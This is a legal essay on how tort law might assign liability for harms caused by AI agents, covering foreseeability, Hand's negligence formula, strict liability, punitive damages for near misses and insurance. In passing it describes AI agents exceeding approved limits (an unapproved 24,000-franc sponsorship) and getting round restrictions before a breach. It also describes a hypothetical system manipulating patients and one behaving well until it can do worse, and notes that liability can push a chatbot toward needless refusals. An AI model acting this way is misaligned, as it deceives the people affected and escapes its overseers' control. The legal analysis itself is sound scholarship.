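In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered a foreseeable kind of injury that had happened in an unforeseeable way. Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it, while they took a break. An eight-year-old boy went in to explore, and one of the lamps fell down the hole. The paraffin vaporised and exploded, severely burning the boy. The judges held that he should recover damages because anyone could have foreseen that a child might burn himself on a lamp, even though nobody could have foreseen the explosion. Lord Reid wrote that the accident came from "a known source of danger", and that its unforeseeable course was no defence.

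This looks very favourable to people injured by AI agents, since agents often do familiar kinds of damage for unfamiliar reasons. But the English Court of Appeal soon avoided that result in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*. Workers had let an asbestos-cement cover slip into a vat of extremely hot liquid. A chemical reaction that nobody then knew about made the liquid erupt, and it burned a man standing nearby. The court accepted that a splash was foreseeable, but treated the eruption as a different kind of accident and found for the employer. Yet a splash and an eruption both burn people with hot liquid, just as a lamp and an exploding lamp both burn them with paraffin. The two cases seem to differ only in how generally the judges described what had happened.

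American courts have sometimes been as generous as the House of Lords in finding harm foreseeable. Abungu mentions two cases in which they did so. In one, a collision sent a railway engine round a circular track until it struck a passenger in a second crash. In the other, a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which killed a bystander when people came to remove the taxi.

### The stove at three levels of description

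A court could describe the stove fire in at least three ways.

- An agent that a resident had told to warm the kitchen by morning turned on the hob at two o'clock, and a dishcloth on the hob caught fire.
- An agent in control of household appliances turned on a source of heat while nobody was watching, and started a fire.
- An AI agent did something that nobody wanted, and it caused damage.

If a court used the narrow description that begins with the resident's instruction, it would excuse the developer, because nobody could have foreseen those events. Descriptions that narrow would excuse nearly every defendant. If the court instead described the event as an agent turning on unwatched heat, the fire would be foreseeable, because a developer that knows its agent will run kitchens could think of that risk in an afternoon. And if the court asked only whether an AI agent might do something unwanted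 and harmful, the answer would always be yes, so foreseeability would not exclude any claim.

Three legal scholars all prefer a fairly general description of the harm, but for different reasons. Lior's *Holding AI Accountable* (2024) divides AI risks into misuse, malfunction and alignment failures, in which a system pursues a goal that people did not give it. She thinks that only alignment failures are difficult for the foreseeability test, because experts constantly predict them as a class but can seldom predict a particular one. She argues that only a very general description would deter such failures properly, since companies could otherwise escape liability for all of them. She also thinks this is fair, because companies know of the problem and sell the technology anyway. She thinks the law needs no change. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, already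 leaves the choice of how general the description should be to the "judgment and common sense" of whoever decides the facts.

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, uses economics to reach a similar position. He compares AI with ordinary products and concludes that tort law needs some refinements but not a new system. Abungu reports his view that a developer or user can be liable in negligence if a reasonable one would have foreseen the category of harm. Weil, who wants designers to carry the risk, also asks courts to take a broad view of foreseeability when deciding proximate cause. But he expects less from negligence than Lior or Herbosch does. His summary of his work, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, lists the need to prove negligence as one of the two main failings of current law. A plaintiff who shows that a harm was foreseeable still has to show that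 the developer was careless about it.

All three are right to reject the narrow description, but "category of harm" could mean either of the other descriptions, and Lior's deterrence argument doesn't establish how broad the category should be. One of her examples shows the danger of making it too broad. As evidence that catastrophic harm from AI is foreseeable, she cites a well-known thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips destroys the earth for raw materials. The thought experiment shows that people have imagined such a harm, but foreseeability requires more than that, because people have imagined almost every kind of harm.

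The Restatement offers a better way to decide how broadly to describe the harm. It limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless. If the developer was careless because it let an agent turn on heat without asking anyone, the risk was fire, so the court should ask whether fire was foreseeable. Suppose instead that the click of the stove woke the resident, who got up to look and fell downstairs. The broadest description, that an AI agent did something unwanted and someone was hurt, would cover the fall. But preventing falls is not why agents are required to ask before heating things, so the developer should not be liable for this one. The rule therefore gives judges a reason to choose the intermediate description in the stove case.

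A general description of the harm still does not settle how much each defendant should pay. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, accepts Lior's point that alignment failures are foreseeable as a class, but objects that this shows only that somebody owed a duty. The smart-home company and the resident could also have foreseen that an agent might start a fire. The trial over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot raised a similar problem. Rane (2026), in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, says Tesla's argument that the driver should have been paying attention did not convince the jury. The jurors did find Tesla partly at fault, but they assigned two-thirds of the fault to the driver.

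### Putting a number on a failure nobody has imagined

Even a foreseeable harm does not make a defendant negligent if preventing it would have been too burdensome. The best-known statement of this idea is in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man in charge was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (*P*), the resulting loss (*L*) and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if *B* is less than *P* × *L*. If the precaution would only make an accident less likely, *P* is the reduction in probability.

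Suppose a developer could run a $2 million safety test before releasing a model. Without the test, the model has a 1% chance of causing a $500 million disaster. The test and the repairs that follow would reduce that chance to 0.4%.

- Expected harm without the test: 1% × $500 million = $5 million.
- Expected harm with the test: 0.4% × $500 million = $2 million.
- Expected saving: $3 million, for a test that costs $2 million.

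A developer that skips the test is negligent. If a further test also costs $2 million but cuts the chance of disaster only from 0.4% to 0.1%, it reduces the expected loss by only $1.5 million, and the developer may reasonably leave it out. That leaves a 0.4% chance of disaster. If the disaster happens, the developer has done all that this calculation requires, and the victims bear the $500 million loss.

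Some scholars reject this balancing of costs when people could be injured. Abungu cites Gregory Keating, who argues that avoiding physical harm has priority over providing benefits, so tort law should require more precaution than the balancing would justify. Keating's standard would probably make the further test compulsory. But the probabilities would still be missing, and without them neither Hand's approach nor Keating's gives much guidance on a danger that nobody has thought of.

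The developer can at least ask how likely the disaster would have to be for the test to be worth its price. The $2 million test removes 60% of the danger, so if *P* is the probability of the disaster without the test, the test is worth buying when 0.6 × *P* × $500 million is more than $2 million. That requires *P* to be above about 0.67%, or 1 in 150. Experts who could never agree on the exact probability might still agree on whether it is above 1 in 150. For a very cheap precaution, the threshold is so low that the developer hardly needs an estimate, which is roughly how the Privy Council reasoned in the second *Wagon Mound* case.

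In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate the chance that the next event will be of a kind not yet seen in a sample, and he credited the idea to Alan Turing. The estimate is the number of kinds of event that have occurred exactly once in the sample, divided by the size of the sample. The reasoning is that if many kinds have turned up only once, there are probably many more that have not turned up at all.

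Suppose the developer runs its household agent 200,000 times in simulated homes, and 40 kinds of dangerous behaviour appear exactly once each. The chance that the next run will show a new kind is about 40 ÷ 200,000, or 1 in 5,000. If two million homes each use the agent once a night, about 400 a night will see dangerous behaviour of a kind that never appeared in testing. The developer therefore cannot claim that it had no reason to expect such behaviours, even though it cannot name any of them.

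The method depends on testers recognising dangerous behaviour when they see it, and on simulated homes resembling real ones. A more serious limit is that it estimates how often surprises will happen, not how bad they will be. Four hundred agents that overheat the bathwater, for example, are a nuisance. To estimate that severity, *L*, the developer has to consider what the agent can control, which requires very little foresight about the model. An agent with no access to the stove cannot burn the building down by turning it on, however unexpectedly it behaves.

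### Abungu's argument from design choices

Abungu, a legal researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues that the developer chose the model's unpredictability, which the discussion so far has treated as a fact the developer has to deal with. His argument has three premises and a conclusion.

- The opacity and autonomy of AI agents result from their developers' design choices.
- A developer that chooses such a risk should not escape liability by pointing to it.
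- Some courts apply foreseeability in a way that would let the developer do so.
- Those courts should therefore ask whether an injury belongs to a foreseeable category, and not whether anyone could have foreseen the particular error.

The premise about design choices comes from work on abstraction by Andrew Selbst, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Elizabeth Kumar. Abstraction means defining a component only by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them. An engineer who defines a coffee machine as something that turns water and beans into coffee, for example, leaves out where the beans come from. Abungu thinks AI developers do something similar when they set a training procedure to maximise accuracy and let it find the rules. They could use decision trees or written rules instead, but they prefer methods that perform better.

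Abungu would change only the rules on duty, and only in states where they obstruct plaintiffs, leaving the law on breach and proximate cause as it is. Judges in those states would accept as foreseeable any personal injury that results from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an autonomous agent. In one of his examples, a hospital agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the operating list, and the patient dies. In a state with a strict approach to duty, the developer might get the case dismissed by arguing that the error came from an odd interaction between the agent and that hospital's data. Under Abungu's rule the case would go to a jury, which could still find that the developer had been careful. His other example is a stove fire much like the one discussed here, except that the resident suffers burns. Because his proposal covers only personal injury, it would not help a neighbour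 who lost only a flat.

Abungu considers three objections to the claim that developers choose unpredictability. One is that abstraction merely hides a system's features, while the unpredictability comes from the technology itself and the limits of what designers can know. He replies that deep learning is itself abstraction, applied to very complex systems, and that developers could make their models considerably more predictable if they thought harder about what they were leaving out.

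Another objection is that AI companies spend heavily on interpretability, the study of how models work inside, so they can hardly have disregarded the problem. Abungu answers that the companies are reacting to difficulties they created, and that they put performance ahead of interpretability. He may be right about their priorities. But a company that sells the best products it can while trying to understand them better is not obviously careless, and showing that it was would require evidence about that particular company.

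The remaining objection is that the whole industry builds models this way, which suggests that the practice is reasonable. Abungu replies that courts do not have to accept an industry's customs, and the law firmly supports him. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway, reasoning that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

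### Whether a predictable model was available

The objection that unpredictability belongs to the technology is the strongest of the three, because it is doubtful that AI developers had anything comparable to the radios that were cheap and on sale in 1932. Abungu concedes that the simpler kinds of model are usually "less accurate or scalable". Bathaee goes further and warns that some types of AI may be impossible to make transparent, in which case a rule requiring transparency would ban them.

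For some tasks, a predictable model of equal ability exists. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that when the data are a table of well-defined facts, a model that people can read often does as well as an opaque one. In one of her examples, a few rules about a person's age, sex and previous offences predict re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial scoring system that American courts have used. A developer that sells an opaque model for such a task has chosen opacity in the way Abungu describes, and has gained little accuracy by it. Some decisions about hospital priorities may be tasks of this kind.

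But nobody has built a readable model that can write software, hold a conversation and navigate an unfamiliar website. Researchers have worked out how small networks perform simple tasks, but as Abungu notes, they still struggle with large ones because a single unit often represents several unrelated concepts. The developer of a general agent could therefore build either an unpredictable agent or a much weaker system, but not a predictable agent of equal ability.

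Building the agent was still a choice, and so was deciding what it could control. Warming a kitchen by morning doesn't require a general agent, because a thermostat with a timer can do it. If people want the agent's other abilities, an engineer can add an ordinary written rule that keeps the stove off until someone in the room presses a button, which makes the stove predictable even though the model isn't. Abungu's premise is much stronger in this form, because it no longer depends on an alternative kind of model that may not exist. It also makes the developer's responsibility depend on the facts. If the smart-home company removed the button against the developer's advice, the choice was mostly the company's.

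The premise that people should not escape liability for risks they choose also needs a limit. Every driver chooses to accept a danger that no amount of care can remove, yet negligence law excuses a careful driver whose brakes fail without warning. If choosing a risk were enough to rule out the excuse, liability would be strict. Abungu avoids this by letting juries decide whether the developer took care. As a result, his reform does less than his argument might suggest. It gets more plaintiffs to a jury, which is valuable, but the developer can still argue there that the harm was unforeseeable. Ramakrishnan would help plaintiffs more at that stage by letting a jury infer carelessness from some kinds of malfunction.

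Abungu also compares his proposal with cases in which courts shifted the burden of proof because the defendant had deprived the plaintiff of evidence. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign that the law required. Nobody saw how they drowned, but a lifeguard would have, so California's Supreme Court required the motel to prove that its failure had not caused the deaths. The comparison fits a developer that kept no logs of what its agent did. It fits less well when evidence is missing only because the model is opaque, since the motel could easily have hired a lifeguard, but no developer can hire someone who fully understands a large model.

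### Culpable ignorance

Philosophers also ask whether ignorance excuses people who brought it about themselves. In "Culpable Ignorance" (1983), Holly Smith discusses a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. The doctor means well and does not know of the danger, but would have known if he had read his medical journals. Smith distinguishes the harmful treatment from what she calls the "benighting act", the earlier failure that left him ignorant of the danger.

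Smith does not find it obvious that the doctor is to blame for the baby's injury, since the doctor believed he was doing what was best when he gave the oxygen. Perhaps he is to blame only for not reading. But then he is no worse than a colleague who read just as little and happened never to treat a premature baby, and many people feel that the doctor who caused the injury is worse. Tort law mostly avoids this difficulty. The doctor must pay damages because he fell below the standard of a competent doctor and a child was injured as a result, while the colleague pays nothing because he injured nobody. A court need not decide how blameworthy the doctor was.

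An AI developer's ignorance counts against it in the same way if it skipped an investigation that would have revealed the danger, and skipping it was unreasonable given what people knew at the time. OpenAI's failure to test GPT-4o for sycophancy, a fault its staff had already discussed, seems to meet these conditions. A developer that was surprised by emergent misalignment before anyone had described it does not, because no reasonable programme of tests would have looked for it. The precaution in Hand's calculation can itself be an investigation, so the developer that saved $2 million by not running a test cannot then rely on its ignorance of what the test would have shown.

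Rane argues that the foreseeability test currently rewards this sort of ignorance. Ordinary people cannot predict how an AI system will fail, because it does not fail as a person would, so what is foreseeable depends largely on how hard the developer has looked. If a court treats only known dangers as foreseeable, a developer that looks harder increases the number of harms it may have to pay for. Ramakrishnan has the same worry about tort liability in general. The rule about what a defendant should have known solves this in principle, because it treats a developer that unreasonably failed to look as if it had looked. But it is far easier for a plaintiff to produce a worrying internal report than to prove that a missing one would have been worrying.

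Rane would make developers prove that they had investigated how their models behave. Courts would presume that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour. A developer could rebut the presumption by publishing full analyses of its model's behaviour, with data that others can check, and by showing that independent testers had tried the model on a representative range of real uses. *Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors* proposes that liability should depend on why an AI system failed, which would require developers to record where each part of their work came from. Both proposals would penalise ignorance, but Rane's deals more directly with developers that prefer not to know, because under her presumption a missing test weakens the developer's case rather than the victim's.

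### The dispute over "rogue" agents

*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) argues that word choice can also help a developer claim this excuse. It objects to calling the agents in the Hugging Face breach "rogue", "autonomous" or "misaligned" on the grounds that a model has no intentions of its own and people at the company set its goals and limits. It warns that investigators who start by asking why the model behaved as it did make the breach look new and unexpected, and so "risk building the company's defense for it". It recommends that they start with who made which decisions, and treat the breach as a conventional failure of safeguards.

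The word "rogue" suggests a particular legal defence. An employer usually has to pay for the wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, but not for those they commit on a "frolic", an outing of their own. If a delivery driver takes the van to visit a friend in another town and hits someone there, the employer may not be liable. A company could try to make the same argument about an AI agent that disobeyed its instructions. Air Canada went further after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a discount, arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and made the airline pay.

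Lior argues that an AI agent cannot go on a frolic because it exists only to carry out tasks for others and has no private life, so whatever it does, even when misaligned, it does for the people and companies behind it. Yao does apply the idea to agents, but mainly to identify the point at which an agent left the plan its user had approved. In one of his cases, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and overnight it committed him to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He had approved approaching the Forum but not the sponsorship.

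Lior and Yao therefore disagree less than they seem to. When an agent departs from its user's instructions, that is a good reason to excuse the user from liability, but not to excuse the developer, who made a product with that tendency. For such agents, Yao himself turns to strict product liability as well as the law on frolics. He also notes that a California statute bars defendants from relying on an AI system's autonomy alone as a defence.

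Nguyen and colleagues are right that an investigation should begin with the conduct of people and companies, since that is what negligence concerns. Their argument about the word "misaligned" is less convincing. A description of how a model behaved is also evidence of what its developer had to guard against, and investigators who refuse to ask why the agents attacked will find it harder to identify the missing safeguard. Lior and Abungu treat misalignment as a known and foreseeable class of failure. A developer that blames an accident on misalignment is citing a danger that AI companies have warned the public about for years.

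## Liability without fault for activities that cannot be made safe

If a tiger mauls a visitor, its keeper has to pay, even if the cage was sound and the animal had never hurt anyone. Dog owners face a more lenient rule at common law, the law judges have built up case by case. A dog's owner is liable without fault only if he knew, or had reason to know, that this particular dog was dangerous, usually because it had attacked someone before. Otherwise the victim has to prove negligence. Many American states now have statutes that make owners pay for a first bite, but the reasoning behind the old distinction still matters. Judges wanted evidence about the individual dog before holding its owner liable without fault because dogs are common, useful and mostly harmless, whereas few people keep tigers and everyone knows they are dangerous.

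A newly trained AI model has something in common with each animal. Like dogs, AI models are common, and most encounters with them end well. But a dog's owner can rely on long experience of how dogs behave, whereas a new model may have abilities that no earlier model had. Under the dog rule, the first people injured by a new model would get no compensation unless they could prove negligence, and an AI agent's first serious accident could do far more harm than a dog bite.

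The dog rule might still make some developers liable. OpenAI's staff had seen agents get round their restrictions weeks before the Hugging Face breach, so in that sense they were like an owner who knows that the dog has bitten before. But developers keep retraining their models, so after an incident a developer could argue that the corrected model is a different dog, one that has never bitten. A court might answer that the developer still had reason to worry about the new model, as a breeder would after one savage litter.

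Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues for strict liability because AI's creators admit they do not know what their technology can do. On that argument, a model is more like an animal of unknown species than like a tiger. But ignorance is not enough for strict liability even under the rule for wild animals. The Restatement (Third) of Torts applies that rule to kinds of animal that people have not generally domesticated and that are likely to injure someone unless restrained, so somebody has to know enough about the species to say that injury is likely.

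### From a flooded mine to a polluted borehole

Judges extended similar reasoning from animals to other dangerous things in *Rylands v Fletcher*. In 1860 a new reservoir in Lancashire burst through old mine shafts beneath it and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. John Rylands, the mill owner who had commissioned the reservoir, had left the work to contractors and did not know about the shafts, but he still had to pay. Mr Justice Blackburn reasoned that anyone who brings onto his land something likely to do mischief if it escapes must keep it in "at his peril". The House of Lords agreed in 1868, but limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land.

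Foreseeability can still decide a case under this rule, as it did in *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994). A tannery had spilled cleaning solvent on its floor for years. The solvent seeped through the ground and polluted a borehole more than a mile away, which a water company had bought to supply the public. The House of Lords accepted that storing such chemicals was a non-natural use of land, but found for the tannery because nobody at the time of the spills could have foreseen that they would pollute the water.

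American law has a comparable requirement. Under § 20 of the Restatement (Third), an activity is abnormally dangerous if it meets two conditions:

- It creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.
- It is not in common usage.

Blasting is the standard example of an activity that carries liability without fault. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* points out that builders need dynamite for tunnels and mines, but that some debris may always land where nobody expected it. The blaster knows that rocks will fly but cannot predict where a particular one will land.

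A developer whose model did something wholly outside human expectation would therefore have a defence under § 20 as well as in negligence. People who want strict liability for AI have to argue that serious harm is predictable even though its form is not, because unpredictability alone does not support their case.

### Whether courts would apply the rule to AI

Calo doubts that judges will hold AI developers strictly liable, because he expects them to regard AI as useful. His doubt has support in the case law. The previous Restatement, which many courts still follow, lists an activity's value to the community among six factors for judges to weigh. The newer version drops that factor but rules out strict liability for any activity in common usage, as Ramakrishnan notes. He expects dangerous abilities to spread to many more developers, which would make it harder to call the activity uncommon.

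A plaintiff could reply that millions of people use AI models but only a handful of companies build the most powerful ones. That reply is risky because the Restatement's commentary treats transmitting electricity as common usage even where a single company does it. The commentary's reason is that the wires run everywhere and most people are connected to them, and a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users seems rather similar.

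Courts have also generally refused to apply the rule to companies that sell dangerous things, as opposed to people who use them. Ramakrishnan cites a 1985 Oregon decision in a case against a gun maker, which required the danger to come from the activity itself, not from someone's improper use. That requirement would protect a developer whose customer misuses a model, but it is a weaker defense when an agent does harm that nobody asked for. Section 20 covers only physical harm, so it would not help a company whose data an agent had copied.

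A legislature can avoid all these obstacles by statute. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would classify developing, training and releasing a frontier model (one of the most advanced) as abnormally dangerous. It would also bar the defence that the model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. Whether a legislature should pass such a bill depends on what strict liability would do that negligence law does not.

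### Careful conduct that does more harm than good

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil imagines running someone over in his SUV. A court would ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger to others. Negligence law makes people do things carefully, but mostly leaves them to decide how much of a dangerous thing to do, which economists call the activity level. The economist Steven Shavell has made this gap central to the case for strict liability.

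Suppose a developer has taken every precaution that is worth its cost, but releasing its model would still cause $15 million of expected harm to other people while earning the developer $10 million. If courts look only at precautions, the developer owes nothing under negligence law, so it releases the model and society is $5 million worse off. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay $15 million to earn $10 million, so it would not release the model. An English judge reasoned similarly in *Powell v Fall* (1880), after sparks from a steam engine set fire to a haystack. He said that if the owner's earnings from the machine will not cover the damage, the machine does the public more harm than good.

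Weil thinks advanced AI fits this pattern because safety researchers have not solved the technical problems. A developer can follow every best practice and still release something dangerous, so the responsible choice may be to wait until the practices improve. He wants developers to make that choice themselves, with their own money at stake, because they know more about their models than any regulator. In a July 2026 paper that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil adds that when a model's behaviour is beyond current science to predict or prevent, courts cannot apply negligence law because they cannot name a reasonable precaution that the developer left out.

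Ramakrishnan answers that a court can call the release itself careless. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. *Bolton v Stone* (1951) concerned a woman hit by a cricket ball outside the ground. Lord Reid said that if people cannot play cricket somewhere without substantial risk to others, they should not play there at all. The club won only because balls so rarely left the ground. Judge Hand's calculation gives the same answer in the $10 million example, because keeping the model back is a precaution that costs $10 million and prevents $15 million of harm. A developer that releases the model is therefore negligent.

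Ramakrishnan also looked for a case in which an AI developer had defended itself by arguing that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. Developers argue instead that they took reasonable precautions, as OpenAI did when the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who had killed himself, sued the company. Ramakrishnan thinks that pleading unpredictability would invite punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish outrageous conduct. Developers' lawyers may therefore avoid an argument that is central to the public debate.

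Courts can condemn the release of a product, but this is easiest when the answer is obvious, as with a drug that nobody should take. A jury would struggle to decide whether a general-purpose model does more harm than good across all its uses. Strict liability avoids that question by leaving the developer to weigh the harms against the benefits, which is an advantage only if the developer's own gains are a fair measure of those benefits.

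### Benefits that the developer does not collect

Suppose the same release also brings $20 million of benefit to people who pay the developer nothing, such as patients who gain from research that the model speeds up. The total benefit is now $30 million and the expected harm is still $15 million, so society gains $15 million if the release goes ahead. Under strict liability, the developer still won't release the model, because it would expect to pay $15 million for a benefit to itself of only $10 million. Negligence law allows the release even if the court examines the decision to go ahead, since stopping it would give up $30 million of benefit to prevent $15 million of harm.

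Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that a model people can use for almost anything is especially likely to benefit people who are not its developer's customers. He thinks vaccines are a similar case, because they also protect people who don't buy them. Lawsuits probably drove some vaccine makers out of the market, and the supply recovered after Congress limited the makers' liability.

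Weil answers that customers will pay higher prices if the benefits exceed the risks. That works when the benefits go to customers. If the $20 million went to paying users, the developer could charge them another $6 million and go ahead with the release. Because the developer cannot charge patients it has never met, Shavell and Weil both propose subsidies for benefits like theirs, in passages that Ramakrishnan quotes. A government grant of $6 million would make the release worthwhile again.

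Ramakrishnan replies that no government could work out the right subsidy for so many uses, and that a grant would not change how the developer trains the model to behave. Suppose a user who pays a flat monthly fee asks a chatbot about the safe dose of a common medicine. The answer is worth $2 to the user. One time in 10 million, the person asking uses the answer to harm himself, causing a $5 million loss. The expected harm is 50 cents, less than the answer is worth, so the chatbot should answer. But the developer earns almost nothing from one more answer and would have to pay the 50 cents, so it has a reason to make the chatbot refuse, however large its grant. The developer would lose subscribers if the chatbot refused too often, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

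Misuse raises the same difficulty. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would pay for the theft because its model taught programming well. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) likewise opposes strict liability for all AI harms, and calls the growing support for it a siren song.

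Weil would make developers pay only for foreseeable harms that arise from what makes the activity inherently dangerous. Ramakrishnan objects that courts could not say which abilities make it so. The ability to attack power grids unaided might qualify, but it is unclear whether the ability to find flaws in complicated software would, and security teams need that ability too. He argues that any sensible line would depend on weighing risks against benefits, which negligence law already does. The Future of Life Institute's bill avoids most of this problem by covering only catastrophic harm, but developers are least likely to be able to pay for harm on that scale.

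### When the damage exceeds the developer's assets

A company cannot lose more than it has. Ramakrishnan imagines a disaster that would cost $200 billion, and a developer that has $5 billion in assets and can choose between three safety programmes. The first three columns below show his figures, and the other two are calculated from them.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Expected cost to society |
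|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The comprehensive programme would be best for society. Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic one, because a disaster would cost it only the $5 billion it has, and 1% of that is $50 million.

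Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law does better here because a careful developer owes nothing. If a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer can avoid liability by spending $50 million, which is less than the $60 million it expects to lose with the basic programme. He thinks the developer would also have a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, but on his figures that incentive is too weak. If the court required the comprehensive programme, the developer would do better to buy the basic one and risk liability, since $60 million is still less than $200 million. Negligence law therefore helps in this example only if the court requires less than the comprehensive programme.

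Some managers may not make these calculations at all. Dean Ball argues in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that when a possible loss is extreme enough, managers tend to avoid thinking about it instead of spending money to prevent it.

### Damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making developers pay before a catastrophe happens, through punitive damages that would "pull forward" liability that nobody could collect afterwards. His example is an AI system that recruits patients for a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. Neither the developer nor the drug company wanted this. Weil calls it a near miss because a more cunning system might have behaved well until it had a chance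 to do something much worse. The patients would recover ordinary compensation, and the court would add damages for the larger risk the developer had taken.

*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* describes the aim as making developers expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and that 1,000 near misses happen for every catastrophe. Each near miss should then carry $1 billion of extra damages, which a large company could pay. If only ten near misses happen for every catastrophe, each should carry $100 billion, which would bankrupt the developer. Weil accepts this limit and would consider requiring official approval before release if near misses turn out to be rare.

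The proposal has other weaknesses. No such catastrophe has happened, so nobody knows the ratio of near misses to catastrophes, and a court would have to rely on experts who may disagree by a factor of 100. The US Supreme Court has also said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages will be constitutional. If the patients in the trial recovered $5 million in ordinary damages, a punitive award of $1 billion would be 200 times that amount.

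Weil himself raises a different worry in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, where he agrees that developers might learn to eliminate the near misses without doing much to prevent the catastrophe. A developer could train the recruiting system to stop telling clumsy lies but leave it just as likely to deceive when the stakes are higher. He would therefore set the highest damages for the kinds of small harm whose prevention also tends to reduce the larger risk. That is sensible, but courts would have to know which kinds those are, and the developers themselves may not know.

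### What insurance can and cannot do

Insurance could restore some of the incentive that bankruptcy removes. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes Weil's framework as including compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous abilities. An insurer that has to pay for a disaster will charge a careless developer more, inspect its work or refuse to cover it. Insurance can also make a developer less careful, since someone else will bear the loss, so the benefit depends on how well the insurer can monitor the developer.

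*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover on the commercial market. Suppose the developer in Ramakrishnan's example had to carry that much, at a price that accurately reflected its safety programme. A disaster would now cost the developer and its insurer $25 billion together. The developer's expected cost would be $260 million with the basic programme, $175 million with the advanced one and $225 million with the comprehensive one, so it would choose the advanced programme. The comprehensive programme would be the cheapest only if the developer and insurer together had more than $37.5 billion at stake.

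According to Trout, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay a $20 billion judgment themselves, while small developers such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic would depend on investors' willingness to put in more money. Trout's estimates date from mid-2025, when OpenAI expected its revenue to more than triple within the year, so they probably understate what the largest developers could pay now.

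Existing insurance policies would rarely cover a catastrophe anyway. Trout reports that they almost certainly exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. He proposes that the law require the few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised insurer that they own jointly. He works for a company that insures AI risks, although it did not fund the research. Ball suggests that something like the nuclear industry's collective insurance may eventually be the answer. Weil rejects one part of that model, the cap that US law puts on what operators have to pay for a nuclear accident. A cap may help victims collect quickly, but it gives the operator no reason to worry about harm above the limit.

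Insurance covers smaller harms better, but unevenly. Insurance brokers expect existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, according to Trout, though insurers have begun to write exclusions for AI. Henson finds in *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance* that standard business policies typically do not cover mental and emotional harm, which many chatbot lawsuits allege.

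Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, makes insurance part of the test for whether a business should pay regardless of fault. He asks what risk remains after reasonable care, who can reduce it and who can insure it. An AI financial adviser fails the test because the remaining risk is a market fall, which the adviser cannot control and which hits all its customers at once. The household agent probably passes because its fires are scattered and roughly predictable in number, so an insurer can price them, and the developer can reduce them. By this reasoning, strict liability works best for frequent, moderate harms like the neighbour's burnt flat and worst for catastrophes, but the Future of Life Institute's bill covers the catastrophes and leaves out the moderate harms.

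### The incentive not to know

Some supporters of strict liability hope it would encourage developers to test more, since an internal report about a danger would hurt a developer less in court if plaintiffs did not have to prove fault. Ramakrishnan only partly agrees. Evidence of fault would still increase damages, because juries punish companies that knew about a danger and did nothing. Evidence that the model caused the harm would also become more useful to plaintiffs, since they would need to prove little else to win.

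He gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the values set in training, so that anyone can download and run it. If a criminal uses a downloaded copy in a cyberattack, the victims may never be able to prove which model the criminal used. If the criminal uses the developer's own service instead, there are logs that could help prove it. Either kind of liability therefore gives the developer a reason to choose the release that is harder to trace. Under negligence law, victims can also argue that publishing the weights was careless, which partly offsets this incentive, but strict liability has no equivalent offset.

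Weil's near-miss damages would make this problem worse. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach voluntarily. A company that expected to owe a billion dollars for harm that might have happened would be much more reluctant to do the same. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to look for harm or to disclose it, but he doubts that any adjustment to liability can fully solve the problem.

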